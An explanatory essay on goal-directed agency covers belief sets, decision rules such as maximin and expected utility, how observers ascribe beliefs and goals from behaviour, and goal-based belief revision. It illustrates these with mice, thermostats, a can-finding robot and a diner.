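# Goal-directed agency as preference over beliefs, and whether deliberation can be observed

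## Goals, beliefs, preferences and deliberation: the basic ideas

Goal-directed agency is the capacity to act in pursuit of a goal. Philosophers, economists, psychologists and AI researchers all study it, and most of them describe it in terms of what a system believes, what it prefers, and how it gets from beliefs and preferences to an action. People readily ascribe this capacity to one another, but they are less sure about insects, companies, chess programs and thermostats. This is partly because there is no settled account of what a system must believe and prefer to count as pursuing a goal, and partly because an observer usually sees only what a system does. Two systems can do the same thing even if one thought carefully first and the other did not think at all.

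*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes a mouse at the centre of a small grid, with a block of cheese either to its left or to its right. The mouse observes where the cheese is and then moves. Suppose it always goes to the side with the cheese. An observer might want to know whether the mouse is pursuing a goal, which goal that is, and whether it weighed the alternatives before it moved. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others, though people tend to treat them as the same question.

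A good result does not prove that anything was aiming at it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. If the pipe were wider, the rock would be the same size. The paper proposes that agents are systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. Its illustration is a mouse on ice, which goes in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse has a 70% chance of getting it by setting out to the right (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and a 30% chance by setting out to the left. If an experimenter reverses the odds on the cheese, these figures swap. A mouse that is after the cheese should then go left, provided it has had the chance to learn of the change, for example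 over repeated trials. If it has had that chance and still goes right, it looks more like the rock.

Finding out which goal the mouse has is a different problem. It may want the cheese, or only the smell of cheese, or the warmer end of the grid if the cheese is always there. As long as these coincide, its turns fit all three goals equally well. MacDermott and colleagues distinguish this problem from their own, which is to measure how far a system pursues a goal.

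Neither answer settles whether the mouse weighed its options. It might have considered both directions and picked the better one, or the smell might have triggered the turn directly. Whether it reaches the cheese doesn't settle this either, because a mouse can pursue cheese competently out of habit, or think hard and still end up in the wrong corner.

### Beliefs, preferences and choice

An agent's belief set is everything it takes to be true. It can be represented as the set of world states that the agent has not ruled out. For the mouse there are two states, cheese on the left and cheese on the right, and so three possible belief sets: only the first state, only the second, or both. The larger the set, the less certain the mouse is about where the cheese is. A mouse that has smelled nothing has both states in its set, and a whiff of cheese from the left removes the state with cheese on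 the right. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2000), in *An Axiomatic Treatment of Three Qualitative Decision Criteria*, model an agent's information this way and allow every non-empty set of states. The number of possible sets grows quickly with the number of states, and ten possible hiding places for the cheese give 1,023 sets.

Such a set can be read as either belief or knowledge. In an earlier and shorter treatment, *On the Foundations of Qualitative Decision Theory* (1996), Brafman and Tennenholtz remark that most authors read it as knowledge. Knowledge cannot be false, so on that reading the set always contains the true state. On the belief reading, the set may leave the true state out. If somebody moves the cheese overnight, the mouse may be certain that it is on the left when it is on the right. The belief reading seems better for thinking about goals, because a mouse that runs confidently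 to an empty corner is still after cheese. On either reading, the set leaves out how likely each state is. Where that matters, as it does on the ice, the model also needs probabilities.

A preference ordering ranks alternatives from better to worse for the agent. The alternatives can be outcomes (cheese above no cheese), actions (left above right), whole futures, or even belief sets. A utility function assigns each alternative a number, with higher numbers for more preferred alternatives. MacDermott and colleagues give their mouse +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, while Kenton and colleagues use 1 and 0. Theorists usually treat two utility functions as equivalent when one is a shifted or stretched copy of the other, so this difference doesn't matter, and the −1 does not mean that the first mouse suffers.

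In the simplest case, a goal is a condition that splits outcomes into achieved and not achieved, such as "the mouse has the cheese". Most animals want several things at once, and then the goal is whatever the preference ordering favours overall, which may be achieved to a greater or lesser degree. Wanting something is weaker than having it as a goal. *Choosing Your Beliefs* (Boella, da Costa Pereira and colleagues, 2007) allows an agent's desires to contradict each other but requires its goals to be consistent. The mouse may desire both the cheese on the left and the nest on the right, but it cannot go both ways at once, so to act it must settle on desires it can satisfy together.

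A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action for each belief set. One policy for the mouse is to go left if it believes the cheese is on the left, and to go right if it believes the cheese is on the right or can't tell. With two actions and three belief sets, there are eight possible policies, including always running away from the cheese. Brafman and Tennenholtz also define a generalised policy, which ranks all the actions for each belief set and so covers what the agent would do if its first choice became unavailable. A policy is a table of what the agent does and when, with no reference to what it wants. With ten hiding places, the table has 1,023 lines. Beliefs and utilities are attractive partly because they can generate the same table from a much shorter description.

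Beliefs and utilities determine a choice only when combined with a decision rule. The best-known rule is to maximise expected utility. The agent multiplies the utility of each of an action's possible results by its probability, adds these up, and picks the action with the highest total. Under maximin, the agent looks only at the worst result each action could have and picks the action whose worst result is best. Under minmax regret, the agent compares each action with the best it could have done in each state and picks the action whose largest shortfall is smallest. Suppose the mouse thinks there is a 10% chance that the cheese is on the right. If the cheese is on the right, it is a whole cheese worth 10 to the mouse, and if it is on the left, it is a scrap worth 2. Staying put yields a crumb worth 1 either way.

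| Action | Cheese on the left | Cheese on the right | Expected utility | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 2 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 10 |
| Go right | 0 | 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 2 |
| Stay | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 9 |

A mouse that maximises expected utility goes left, one that follows maximin stays where it is, and one that minimises its largest regret goes right. The three mice have the same beliefs and value the same things to the same degree, and differ only in their decision rule. Someone who sees a mouse stay put therefore cannot conclude that it prefers crumbs to cheese, because it may just be cautious.

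### Deliberation and stored responses

All of these definitions describe what an agent chooses, but not how it chooses. The mouse's turn may fit expected-utility maximisation perfectly even if the mouse never calculated an expected utility.

The term "deliberation" describes how an agent chooses its actions. The AI researcher Oliver Sourbut divides it into proposing, promoting and acting. Proposing means generating candidates from the agent's current state. Promoting means weighting them by some criterion, either by scoring each one separately or by comparing them with one another. Acting means turning the weighted candidates into activity, in the simplest case by carrying out the one with the most weight. A deliberating mouse would come up with "go left" and "go right", rate each by whether it expects to find cheese there, and go in the direction it rated higher. If there is only ever one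 candidate, there is nothing to weigh, and Sourbut classes the process as a reaction. A thermostat reacts, since it switches the boiler on or off without considering alternatives.

Taken literally, the decomposition applies widely. Sourbut applies it to natural selection, to ant colonies looking for food, and to climbing plants, whose tendrils try out several directions before the plant commits its growth to one. The everyday sense of "deliberation" is narrower, because it requires the process to compare candidates by their expected results. This sense is more useful for questions about agency. The mouse that pictures an empty corner and decides against going there meets the requirement. Natural selection doesn't, because it produces variants and keeps those that do well without forecasting how any of them will do.

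A second mouse has learned, over many trials, to turn towards the smell of cheese. When the smell comes from the left, it goes left without proposing or comparing other options. The two mice have made the same turn on every trial so far, so a record of those trials would not distinguish them, but they may behave differently when something changes. If an experimenter blocks the left-hand passage in full view of both, the deliberating mouse can drop "go left" from its list at once, while the other may push at the barrier until it has learned a new response. This test is only a rough guide, since a mouse could also have a stored response to barriers.

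Success is an even poorer guide, because a system that generates a single excellent candidate can outdo one that carefully compares a dozen bad ones. Sourbut's example is gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, which computes one good adjustment at each step and makes it without comparing alternatives. Natural selection tries enormous numbers of variants and often takes far longer to reach a comparable result.

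The same animal can deliberate about some things and respond automatically to others. Boella and colleagues suggest that agents plan when a task is difficult or unusual, when the stakes are high, or when several tasks need coordinating, and that simple stimulus-response rules may be enough otherwise. For example, a mouse might deliberate about which way to go and then place its paws by reflex.

A stored response can also fit a goal because of the process that produced it. Kenton and colleagues point out that if someone rewired a heater to cool the room, the existing thermostat would behave as before, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different one. By their definition, the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is. Similarly, the habitual mouse's fixed habit would not adapt to a new layout, but the mouse would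 adapt if it were still learning, so whether it has a goal depends on how much of its history one includes.

### The intentional stance

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes a way to attribute goals to a thing without any information about the process that produces its behaviour. An observer can predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up, or from what somebody designed it to do, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. The observer can also take the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicting that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For beliefs, the working rule is to credit the system with the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available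 to it. The mouse has smelled cheese on the left, so the observer credits it with the belief that there is cheese on the left. Mice need food, so the observer assumes that it wants the cheese and predicts that it will go left. Dennett applies the strategy to chess computers, clams and, half in jest, thermostats. He holds that any system whose behaviour the strategy reliably predicts really is a believer, which other philosophers dispute. The procedure determines whether the mouse has a goal and which goal it has, and it works equally well whether the mouse deliberates or just follows its nose.

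### Three meanings of "preference over beliefs"

Definitions of agency that combine beliefs with preferences sometimes use the phrase "preference over beliefs", which can mean quite different things. It can mean a ranking of actions for each belief set. For example, the mouse ranks left above right when it thinks the cheese is on the left, and reverses the order when it thinks otherwise. Its beliefs determine which ranking applies, but are not themselves ranked. Brafman and Tennenholtz's generalised policy is a preference of this kind.

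Preference over beliefs may instead mean a ranking of the belief sets themselves. Suppose the mouse is sure that the cheese is on the left and that the left-hand passage is open, and then learns that they cannot both be true. It has to give up one of these beliefs, and it could choose between the two revised belief sets by what each would let it achieve. Boella and colleagues study this sort of choice. The two meanings are easy to confuse. *A Qualitative Linear Utility Theory for Spohn's Theory of Epistemic Beliefs* (2013) contrasts comparing acts while the state of belief stays fixed with comparing states of belief while the act stays fixed, and notes that the second approach has caused confusion about what the preference is meant to express.

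Finally, an agent may value a state of belief or aim at one. A mouse that explores an empty grid just to find out what is there appears to want information, whether or not it finds cheese. Active inference, a theory of perception and action, includes something like this in its general account of agents. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) explain in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* that the theory represents what an agent wants as a probability distribution over states or observations, and measures how far the agent's own continually updated distribution diverges from it.

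## Ascribing beliefs and preferences to a system from what it does

An observer who takes Dennett's intentional stance ascribes to a system the beliefs and desires it ought to have. This doesn't help much in choosing between two quite different sets of beliefs that both seem reasonable. The computer scientist John McCarthy had already proposed a way to choose between them in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) and tried it on a thermostat.

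McCarthy's thermostat turns the heating off when the room is one degree above the set temperature, turns it on when the room is one degree below, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribes three possible beliefs to it (the room is too cold, the room is too hot, the room is OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no belief about whether the heating is on, and none about its own beliefs. He concedes that nobody needs these ascriptions to understand a thermostat, but he chose a simple example to show clearly what ascribing beliefs involves. The ascription is still slightly useful because the same three beliefs fit thermostats that measure temperature in different ways.

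Ascribing beliefs is more useful when something breaks. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house became too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was too cold. Neither thermostat had a false belief, and the cause was a stuck valve. McCarthy thinks ascribing beliefs can be useful even to someone who has a program's complete listing. The program's current state may be hard to observe, a simulation may run a billion times too slowly, and it is often easier to identify a false belief and then look for the code that produced it.

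### Judging a whole set of beliefs

It is easy to write a rule that gives the beliefs of one well-understood machine in each of its internal states, as McCarthy did for the thermostat. He doubted that any single rule could do this for all machines in all surroundings, so he proposed a "second order structural definition", which sets conditions that a good assignment of beliefs must meet for a given machine in a given world. A good assignment gives the machine the beliefs we would expect it to have, whether or not they are true.

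His conditions are informal. The beliefs should include some of their own obvious consequences, be as consistent as possible, and change for sensible reasons, such as a new observation. Some beliefs can express goals, in the form "it would be good if ...", and the machine should do what it believes will achieve those goals. An assignment of beliefs is better if it explains more of the machine's behaviour this way. If the machine makes assertions, it should believe them, unless the observer also ascribes a goal that involves lying. Finally, the observer should prefer to ascribe fewer beliefs, and therefore ascribes none to a stone.

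Several assignments may meet these conditions about equally well, in which case McCarthy would credit the machine only with the beliefs that all the reasonably good assignments share. He expected serious rival assignments to be rare, and compared the task to solving a cryptogram, where people almost never find two different solutions unless the message is very short. But a thermostat does so little that more than one assignment can fit its behavior. McCarthy himself offers a second assignment for it, with one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and says that it isn't clear which is better. A mouse that has made one turn in a grid also provides little evidence for choosing between assignments.

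### The mental-level model

McCarthy thought his conditions should stay rather vague. Brafman and Tennenholtz, in *Action Prediction Using a Mental-Level Model*, replaced them with a formal model in which an observer can calculate whether a given belief set fits. Their example is a robot that must find a small can. The can is at one of three places, A, B or C, from left to right, and the robot can recognise it from 2 metres away.

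In the model, the robot's local state is the information it has, which consists of its position reading and whether it has seen the can. A possible world combines a local state with a state of the surroundings, here the position of the can. Until the robot sees the can, its information is compatible with three worlds, one for each place the can could be. Brafman and Tennenholtz say the robot knows whatever is true in all three.

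A belief assignment picks out the worlds that the robot takes seriously in each local state. It must pick at least one world, and it can only pick worlds consistent with the robot's information. These worlds are the robot's belief set. If the can is at A or B in all of them, the robot believes that the can is not at C.

Each whole future has a utility, which in the example is 30 minus the number of metres the robot travels to reach the can. A policy (Brafman and Tennenholtz call it a protocol) can lead to a different future in each world, so they evaluate it by its perceived outcome, a list of utilities with one for each world in the belief set. Suppose the robot believes {A, B} and considers going to A and then, if the can isn't there, to B. A is about 11 metres away, and B is about 4 metres beyond it. If the can is at A, the robot travels 11 metres and the utility is 19. If it is at B,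 the robot travels 15 metres and the utility is 15. The perceived outcome is therefore (19, 15). It has no entry for C, even if the policy would turn out badly with the can there.

The robot also needs a decision rule to compare these lists. Maximin uses the policy's worst entry, 15, while the principle of indifference uses the average, 17. Brafman and Tennenholtz's agency hypothesis is that in each local state, the agent follows a policy whose perceived outcome is at least as good, by its decision rule, as that of any other policy open to it.

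The policy just described probably doesn't meet this demanding condition. The robot can see 2 metres ahead, so it could turn towards B before reaching an empty A. That would shorten the second journey without lengthening the first, unless A and B lie in a straight line from its starting point.

To ascribe beliefs, the observer works backwards from the robot's path, utilities and decision rule to a belief set that would make that path the best one. There are seven candidate sets. In the example, the robot sets off along the left-hand side. If it were sure of a single place, it would head straight there. With {B, C} it would keep further to the right, and with {A, B, C} it would do better to go up the middle. Brafman and Tennenholtz conclude that the robot believes {A, B} under both maximin and the principle of indifference. They don't discuss {A, C}, which an observer would also have to rule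 out.

The observer can now predict that the robot will carry on until it can see whether the can is at A or B. If the robot sees the can at B, the observer drops A from the robot's belief set and expects it to turn right. This prediction depends on an assumption about how beliefs change. Brafman and Tennenholtz propose that the agent keeps every world in its old belief set that is compatible with the new information, and forms a new set only if none are left. For example, if the robot finds A and B empty, it has to form a new belief set with the can at C.

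Brafman and Tennenholtz also prove that this assumption restricts the observer very little. Their proof covers agents that remember all their earlier local states and satisfy a version of the sure-thing principle (if one action is better than another given each of two belief sets, it is also better given the two combined). If an observer can ascribe beliefs to such an agent at the beginning and at every fresh start, then the observer can ascribe beliefs that follow the rule throughout. This makes the rule convenient for prediction, but a successful ascription is little evidence of how the agent really updates. They accept that the agent may have no explicit beliefs, and that what passes for updating may be "some complex assembler routine".

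### What the observer has assumed

To conclude that the robot believes {A, B}, the observer has to assume both its utilities and its decision rule. Suppose the floor on the right is rough and the robot's designers programmed it to avoid rough ground. It might then keep to the left even if it had no information about where the can was. Or suppose finding the can is worth 1 and not finding it is worth 0, however far the robot travels. A robot that will search all three places if necessary then gets 1 in every world, so its path is optimal for all seven belief sets. The observer can infer {A, B} from the path only because travelling is assumed to lower the robot's utility.

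The belief an observer ascribes to the robot also depends on the decision rule the observer assumes. Suppose A is the nearest of the three places and the robot drives straight to it. An observer who assumes the robot follows maximin will conclude that it is sure the can is there. But the robot might be an optimist that judges each policy by its best possible result. It would then go to A even if it believed {A, B, C}, and the observer would be wrong to think it was sure.

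Brafman and Tennenholtz defend assuming the goals in advance by arguing that people design machines for a purpose, so an observer often knows what a machine is for. This seems reasonable for a robot built to fetch cans. It helps less with a mouse, and not at all when the question is whether the system has a goal. In McCarthy's approach, the observer judges beliefs and goals together and doesn't need to know the goals in advance, but this leaves more room for rival answers.

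### Goals as preferences "other things equal"

Even an observer who knows the robot's goal may not know its utilities. *Preferential Semantics for Goals* (Wellman and Doyle, 1991) works out how much one can infer about an agent's preference ordering from its goal. It gives a counterexample to the simplest view, that an agent prefers every outcome in which its goal holds to every outcome in which it doesn't. A hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas may get them late, get bad ones, or slip on a peel along the way, and some of these outcomes may be worse for it than having no bananas.

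They therefore compare only outcomes that differ in whether the proposition holds and are otherwise alike. They describe an outcome by a pair (*g*, *r*), where *g* records whether the proposition holds and *r* records everything else. The proposition is a goal if, for every *r* that is possible both with it and without it, the agent likes the outcome with it at least as much as the outcome without it. It is a strict goal if the agent also likes the outcome with it better for at least one *r*. Having bananas is a goal for the monkey if it would rather have them than not, given the same delay and the same bruises.

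What counts as a goal can then depend on how the observer describes "everything else". Wellman and Doyle imagine someone who prefers wearing a raincoat in the rain and prefers not wearing one when it is dry. If the description has separate entries for whether the person is wearing a raincoat and whether they are in the rain, neither wearing a raincoat nor going without one is a goal, because the preference reverses with the weather. But suppose the observer replaces the entry about rain with two others, "wearing a raincoat and not in the rain" and "not wearing a raincoat and not in the rain". When it is dry, taking off the coat changes both of these, so other things are no longer equal and the comparison doesn't count. Only comparisons made in the rain remain, so wearing a raincoat becomes a goal.

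The problem in the raincoat example is general. Wellman and Doyle prove that if, under some description, neither a proposition nor its opposite is a strict goal, then either the agent is indifferent to the proposition under every description, or the proposition is a strict goal under one description and its opposite is a strict goal under another. This reversal cannot happen if the proposition is a goal under a description whose entries can vary in every combination, because it is then a goal under every other description too. Often the best remedy is to name a more basic goal, such as staying dry.

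Goals also leave many choices open. If the robot wants both the can and a full battery, it prefers having both to having one, other things equal, but we can't infer whether it would give up the can to save the battery. We also can't infer how much it minds travelling from the fact that it wants the can. That goal is consistent with a utility of 30 minus the distance, which led to {A, B}, and with a utility that ignores distance, which didn't let us identify the beliefs. An observer who is told only the goal therefore can't yet work out the beliefs.

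### Goal-seeking agents

There may also be no set of beliefs that fits what a system does. In *Belief Ascription and Mental-level Modelling*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (1994) ask when we can treat an entity as having beliefs, which they call the question of adequacy. They characterise a class of goal-seeking agents as a step towards an answer. In a later paper, *On the Axiomatization of Qualitative Decision Criteria*, they characterise conditions under which an observer can ascribe beliefs to an agent that follows maximin. Lang (2004), in *A Preference-based Interpretation of Other Agents' Actions*, uses "goal-seeking" for agents with binary preferences, which care only about whether they achieve the goal.

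An ascription can fail with utilities of this kind. Suppose the robot gets utility 1 if it finds the can and 0 if it doesn't. It could be certain of finding the can by searching all three places, so the agency hypothesis requires it to follow a policy that succeeds in every world it takes seriously. If it checks A and then stops for good, its belief set must be {A}. If it never moves, it succeeds in no world, so no belief set explains its behavior, and the observer has to give up either the goal or the model.

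Things are less clear when the agent can't be certain of success. For example, a mouse that can visit only one corner might sit still. If it believes the cheese could be on either side, the worst result of every policy is 0. Under maximin, sitting still is therefore as good as anything else, and the mouse counts as seeking cheese without knowing where to look. If it goes by the average instead, moving either way is worth 0.5 and sitting still is worth 0, so no belief set fits its behavior. Whether an idle mouse counts as pursuing cheese therefore depends on the decision rule, which is a little awkward.

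Sometimes the observer knows what an agent believes and wants to find its utilities instead. Brafman and Tennenholtz dealt with this problem in their 1996 paper, for agents that follow maximin. When there are only two actions, suitable utilities exist exactly when the agent's policy is "closed under union". This means that if the agent takes an action given one belief set, and takes the same action given another, it also takes it given the two sets combined. One of their examples is a policy for wearing a sweater. Suppose that the right choice is always worth 3, that an unnecessary sweater is worth 2 in mild weather and 0 in hot weather, and that having no sweater in the cold is worth 1. Maximin then reproduces the whole policy:

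| Weather not ruled out | Worst result with sweater | Worst result without | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 3 | 1 | Sweater |
| Mild | 2 | 3 | No sweater |
| Hot | 0 | 3 | No sweater |
| Cold or mild | 2 | 1 | Sweater |
| Cold or hot | 0 | 1 | No sweater |
| Mild or hot | 0 | 3 | No sweater |
| Cold, mild or hot | 0 | 1 | No sweater |

With two actions and seven belief sets there are 128 possible policies, and 26 of them are closed under union. So the claim that someone's sweater habits fit maximin could be false, although a habit chosen at random would fit about one time in five. For more than two actions, Brafman and Tennenholtz consider how the agent ranks all of them and require a further condition similar to transitivity.

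A sensible person can fail the test. Brafman and Tennenholtz describe Alex, who likes Swiss chocolate and dislikes all other kinds. He eats an unmarked bar if he knows that it is either Swiss or American, or that it is either Swiss or French. To satisfy closure under union, he must also eat it if it could be any of the three. But he might reasonably accept an even chance of Swiss chocolate and refuse a one-in-three chance. If he did, no utilities would make him a maximin agent, and an observer who insisted on maximin would have to call him irrational.

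### Inferring goals and beliefs together

Lang considers the case where the observer doesn't know the goal. He imagines an actor who moves around a map of nine places, A to I, and who doesn't know that anyone is watching. The actor starts at A, wants to reach one of the nine places, and goes first to D. If the observer assumes that the actor always takes a shortest route, the destination must be D, G or I. If the observer assumes only that the actor takes no useless steps, E, F and H are also possible. The goals the observer can ascribe therefore depend on how well the observer assumes the actor plans.

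Next, the actor goes from D to C. Since C is next to A, no destination now fits the shortest-route assumption. The observer could conclude that the actor isn't pursuing any of these goals, but Lang also sketches a less strict approach. For each goal, the observer divides the cost of the best plan that begins with the moves already made by the cost of the best plan from the start. A result of 1 means that the actor has wasted nothing. If each move costs the same, E is the most plausible destination, because reaching it through D and C takes three moves and the best route takes two.

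If the actor's beliefs are also unknown, different combinations of beliefs and goals can explain the same actions. One of Lang's examples amounts to a person with two lamps who checks the second, finds it on, and flips the switch of the first. They may have thought the first lamp was on and wanted only the second on, or thought the first was off and wanted both on. Lang assumes that an actor's beliefs may be incomplete but are never false, so an observer who can see the first lamp can rule out one of these explanations. Without that assumption, both remain possible even if the observer sees the lamp.

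Bad planning may also explain what an actor does. An observer who assumes that the actor always plans perfectly has to explain every detour by an odd belief or an odd goal. Jago (2006), in *Belief and bounded rationality*, objects that approaches like Dennett's start by treating agents as perfectly rational and revise this downwards where necessary. Jago argues that the revision is harder than it looks, and prefers an account of belief that doesn't start from perfect rationality. Lang's looser assumptions about routes allow for imperfect planners, but the observer still has to decide in advance how imperfect the actor is.

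Like the intentional stance, these methods work whether or not the actor deliberates. McCarthy suggested a test for deliberate action, in which an output is deliberate if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. To apply the test, the observer needs a model in which the intentions can change while everything else stays the same, and McCarthy thought such a model would usually be only approximate. Passing the test also doesn't show that the machine compared several options, since a machine with one stored response for each intention would pass.

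In Lang's work, the observer makes an assumption about when the actor deliberates. Suppose the observer knows that the actor wants to reach E by a shortest route, and sees the actor go the wrong way, from A to F. If the actor can reconsider along the way, the observer should expect a return to A. If the actor did all the thinking before setting out and is only carrying out the plan, the observer can predict nothing, because no shortest route to E begins by going to F. The actor's next move could therefore count as evidence of reconsidering. But Lang proves that the two assumptions always lead the observer to the same conclusion about an unknown goal if the preference ordering ranks every pair of plans, as it does when shorter plans are better.

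## Ranking sets of beliefs by the goals they allow

Brafman and Tennenholtz's rule for changing beliefs gives little guidance when new information rules out every world in an agent's belief set. The agent must then form a new belief set, and often has several to choose from. Philosophers and computer scientists call this problem belief revision, and some of them have proposed that the agent should choose partly by what each belief set would let it achieve. The agent would then have a preference ordering over belief sets, which might seem a natural way to define having a goal.

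In an example from Boella and colleagues, a diner believes that today is a public holiday and that a favourite restaurant is open. Someone trustworthy then says that the restaurant closes on public holidays. The diner can't keep both beliefs, but giving up either one would remove the contradiction.

### What the standard theory leaves open

The dominant theory of belief revision is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) still calls it the "gold standard". In AGM, a belief set contains everything that follows logically from its members. Nobody believes all the consequences of their beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi reads the set as what a person is committed to believing.

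The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) lists six basic requirements for revising beliefs. The new belief set must include the new information and every logical consequence of the beliefs in the set, and it must be consistent unless the new information contradicts itself. It can contain only what follows from the old beliefs and the new information together. If the new information is compatible with the old beliefs, the agent adds it and gives nothing up. Logically equivalent pieces of information must lead to the same result.

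These requirements don't narrow down the diner's beliefs much. There are four possible states of the world, since it may or may not be a holiday and the restaurant may or may not be open. The diner had ruled out every state except "holiday and open", which the new information rules out. That leaves "holiday and closed", "no holiday and open" and "no holiday and closed". The six requirements let the diner adopt any non-empty set of these three states, so there are seven permissible belief sets.

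AGM also has two supplementary requirements on how an agent's responses to related pieces of information fit together. An agent that meets all eight requirements behaves as if it had ranked every state by plausibility and, on learning something, adopted the most plausible states in which it is true. AGM doesn't specify this ranking. Gärdenfors suggested giving up the beliefs with the least explanatory power first, so that an agent would keep a law of nature and abandon a single observation. This doesn't help choose between the diner's two beliefs, which both concern ordinary facts about today.

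People with the same beliefs may revise them differently. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently, while Bob's belief about Smith rests on his belief that she will vote for it if and only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party won't support the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to.

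If the diner finds "holiday and closed" and "no holiday and open" equally plausible, and both more plausible than the remaining state, then under AGM the diner keeps both as possibilities and remains undecided. In indeterministic belief revision, the diner could come to believe either one. Boella and colleagues start from this kind of revision and ask how an agent should choose.

### Letting goals decide

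Their agent has beliefs, desires, and rules of the form "if the agent believes X and desires Y, it also desires Z". A candidate goal set is any consistent set of the agent's desires. It is feasible if a planner, given the agent's beliefs, could find actions that would achieve every goal in the set. The empty set is always feasible, and a feasible set remains feasible if the agent drops some of its goals.

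Each desire has a positive payoff, and the value of a goal set is the sum of its payoffs. The agent pursues the feasible goal set with the highest total. To choose between revised belief sets, it finds the best feasible goal set under each one and adopts the belief set whose best goal set has the highest total. If two belief sets tie, the agent can choose between them at random, and the choice affects what it pursues only if they support different goals.

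Suppose the diner wants to eat at the restaurant, which is worth 100, and to avoid the drive there, which is worth 10, but can't do both. If the diner believes that it is not a holiday and the restaurant is open, the best feasible goal is to eat there. If the diner believes that it is a holiday and the restaurant is closed, eating there isn't feasible, and the best goal is to avoid the drive. The first set of beliefs allows the more valuable goal, so the diner ranks it higher, gives up the belief that it is a holiday, and drives to the restaurant.

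What the diner actually gets also depends on whether the belief is true:

| What the diner believes and does | Restaurant is in fact open | Restaurant is in fact closed |
|---|---|---|
| Believes it is open, drives there | 100 | 0 |
| Believes it is closed, stays at home | 10 | 10 |

Boella and colleagues defend the choice by considering each case in turn. If the diner didn't mind driving, both entries in the bottom row would be 0. Believing that the restaurant is open would then do better if it is open and no worse if it is closed. This is a good argument for driving there, but it fails if the diner minds the drive, because a wasted journey is then worse than staying at home.

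The ranking ignores the possibility of a wasted journey because it scores each belief set by what the agent would achieve if those beliefs were true. With the values in the table, this does no harm as long as the two possibilities are about equally likely, because driving is worth 50 on average and staying at home is worth 10. But if avoiding the drive were worth 60, staying at home would be better on average, and the diner would still rank "open" higher because 100 is more than 60. Boella and colleagues assume that the agent has no information making the holiday much more likely, but this doesn't solve the problem, which arises even when the chances are equal.

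Boella and colleagues' main example is a politician who wants to be re-elected. The politician believes that liberal policies reduce unemployment, that public spending also reduces it, and that lower unemployment leads to re-election. A trusted source then says that a liberal policy does not lead to re-election. They conclude that the politician should give up the belief that liberal policies reduce unemployment, because more public spending would then still be a way to get re-elected.

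This is plausible, but their formal version has a flaw. In the logic they use, denying "if there is a liberal policy, there is re-election" is equivalent to asserting that there is a liberal policy and no re-election. A politician who accepts this can't consistently expect to win, whichever other belief they give up. The 2007 paper lists re-election as infeasible under one belief set, then later selects it as the goal under the same set. The restaurant example doesn't have this problem.

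### Wishful thinking

Boella, da Costa Pereira and colleagues (2009) argue in *The role of goals in belief selection* that their agent doesn't engage in wishful thinking, even though it chooses beliefs by its goals. They define wishful thinking as deciding what to believe by what would be desirable to imagine, instead of by evidence or rationality.

Suppose the diner loves public holidays even more than the restaurant. That desire is no reason to believe that today is a holiday, even though the diner would then believe that their strongest desire had come true. The belief doesn't affect whether today is a holiday, and if it isn't one, the diner stays at home and misses a meal.

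The 2007 definitions don't guarantee this result. A desire that the diner believes is already satisfied needs no plan, so the definitions allow it to count as a feasible goal. The holiday-loving diner could then rank "holiday and closed" higher. The 2009 paper adds the condition that a desire can become a goal only if the agent's beliefs neither guarantee it nor rule it out, and the agent has a way to achieve it. A diner who believes it is a holiday therefore can't have the holiday as a goal. The 2009 paper also compares belief sets by what the agent would achieve in each possible state of the world, as in the table, so merely believing that a desire has come true doesn't count in a belief set's favor.

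Reasoning case by case is valid only if the agent's beliefs don't affect which case is true. Boella and colleagues illustrate this with a well-known fallacy about nuclear weapons. If there is no war, weapons are a waste of money, and if there is a war, everyone dies anyway, so disarming seems better either way. The argument ignores that disarming may affect whether there is a war. The diner's beliefs don't affect the restaurant's opening hours, but a job candidate's belief that an interview will go well may help it go well.

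A desire and a goal may also favour the same belief. A diner who would like it not to be a holiday and wants to eat out does best to believe that it isn't a holiday. Boella and colleagues consider this rational because the belief leads the diner to go to the restaurant, not because the diner would like it to be true. Someone who knew only what the diner believed could not tell which reason produced it.

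The 2009 paper then compares three rules for choosing a belief set: maximin; what the paper calls "wishful thinking", which chooses the belief set with the best possible result; and the neutral criterion, which compares every possible result of one belief set with every possible result of the other and counts the wins and losses. In the table above, maximin favours believing that the restaurant is closed (10 against 0), and the neutral criterion gives a tie. Only "wishful thinking" favours believing that it is open, which is what Boella and colleagues' own 2007 ranking recommends. They get the same three results for a politician who wants re-election most but would also like to avoid spending more.

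I think the name is the main problem. Choosing the belief set with the best possible result is optimistic, but it isn't the fault they set out to exclude. If the holiday-loving diner doesn't mind driving, the best possible result is a holiday, which can happen whichever belief set the diner adopts. The optimistic rule therefore doesn't require the diner to believe in the holiday.

The neutral criterion also supports their advice better than they report. For a politician who wants only re-election, they find a tie between the two belief sets because they count some equal results as wins, though their definition scores these as 0. With the correct scores, the criterion favours the belief set that keeps re-election possible.

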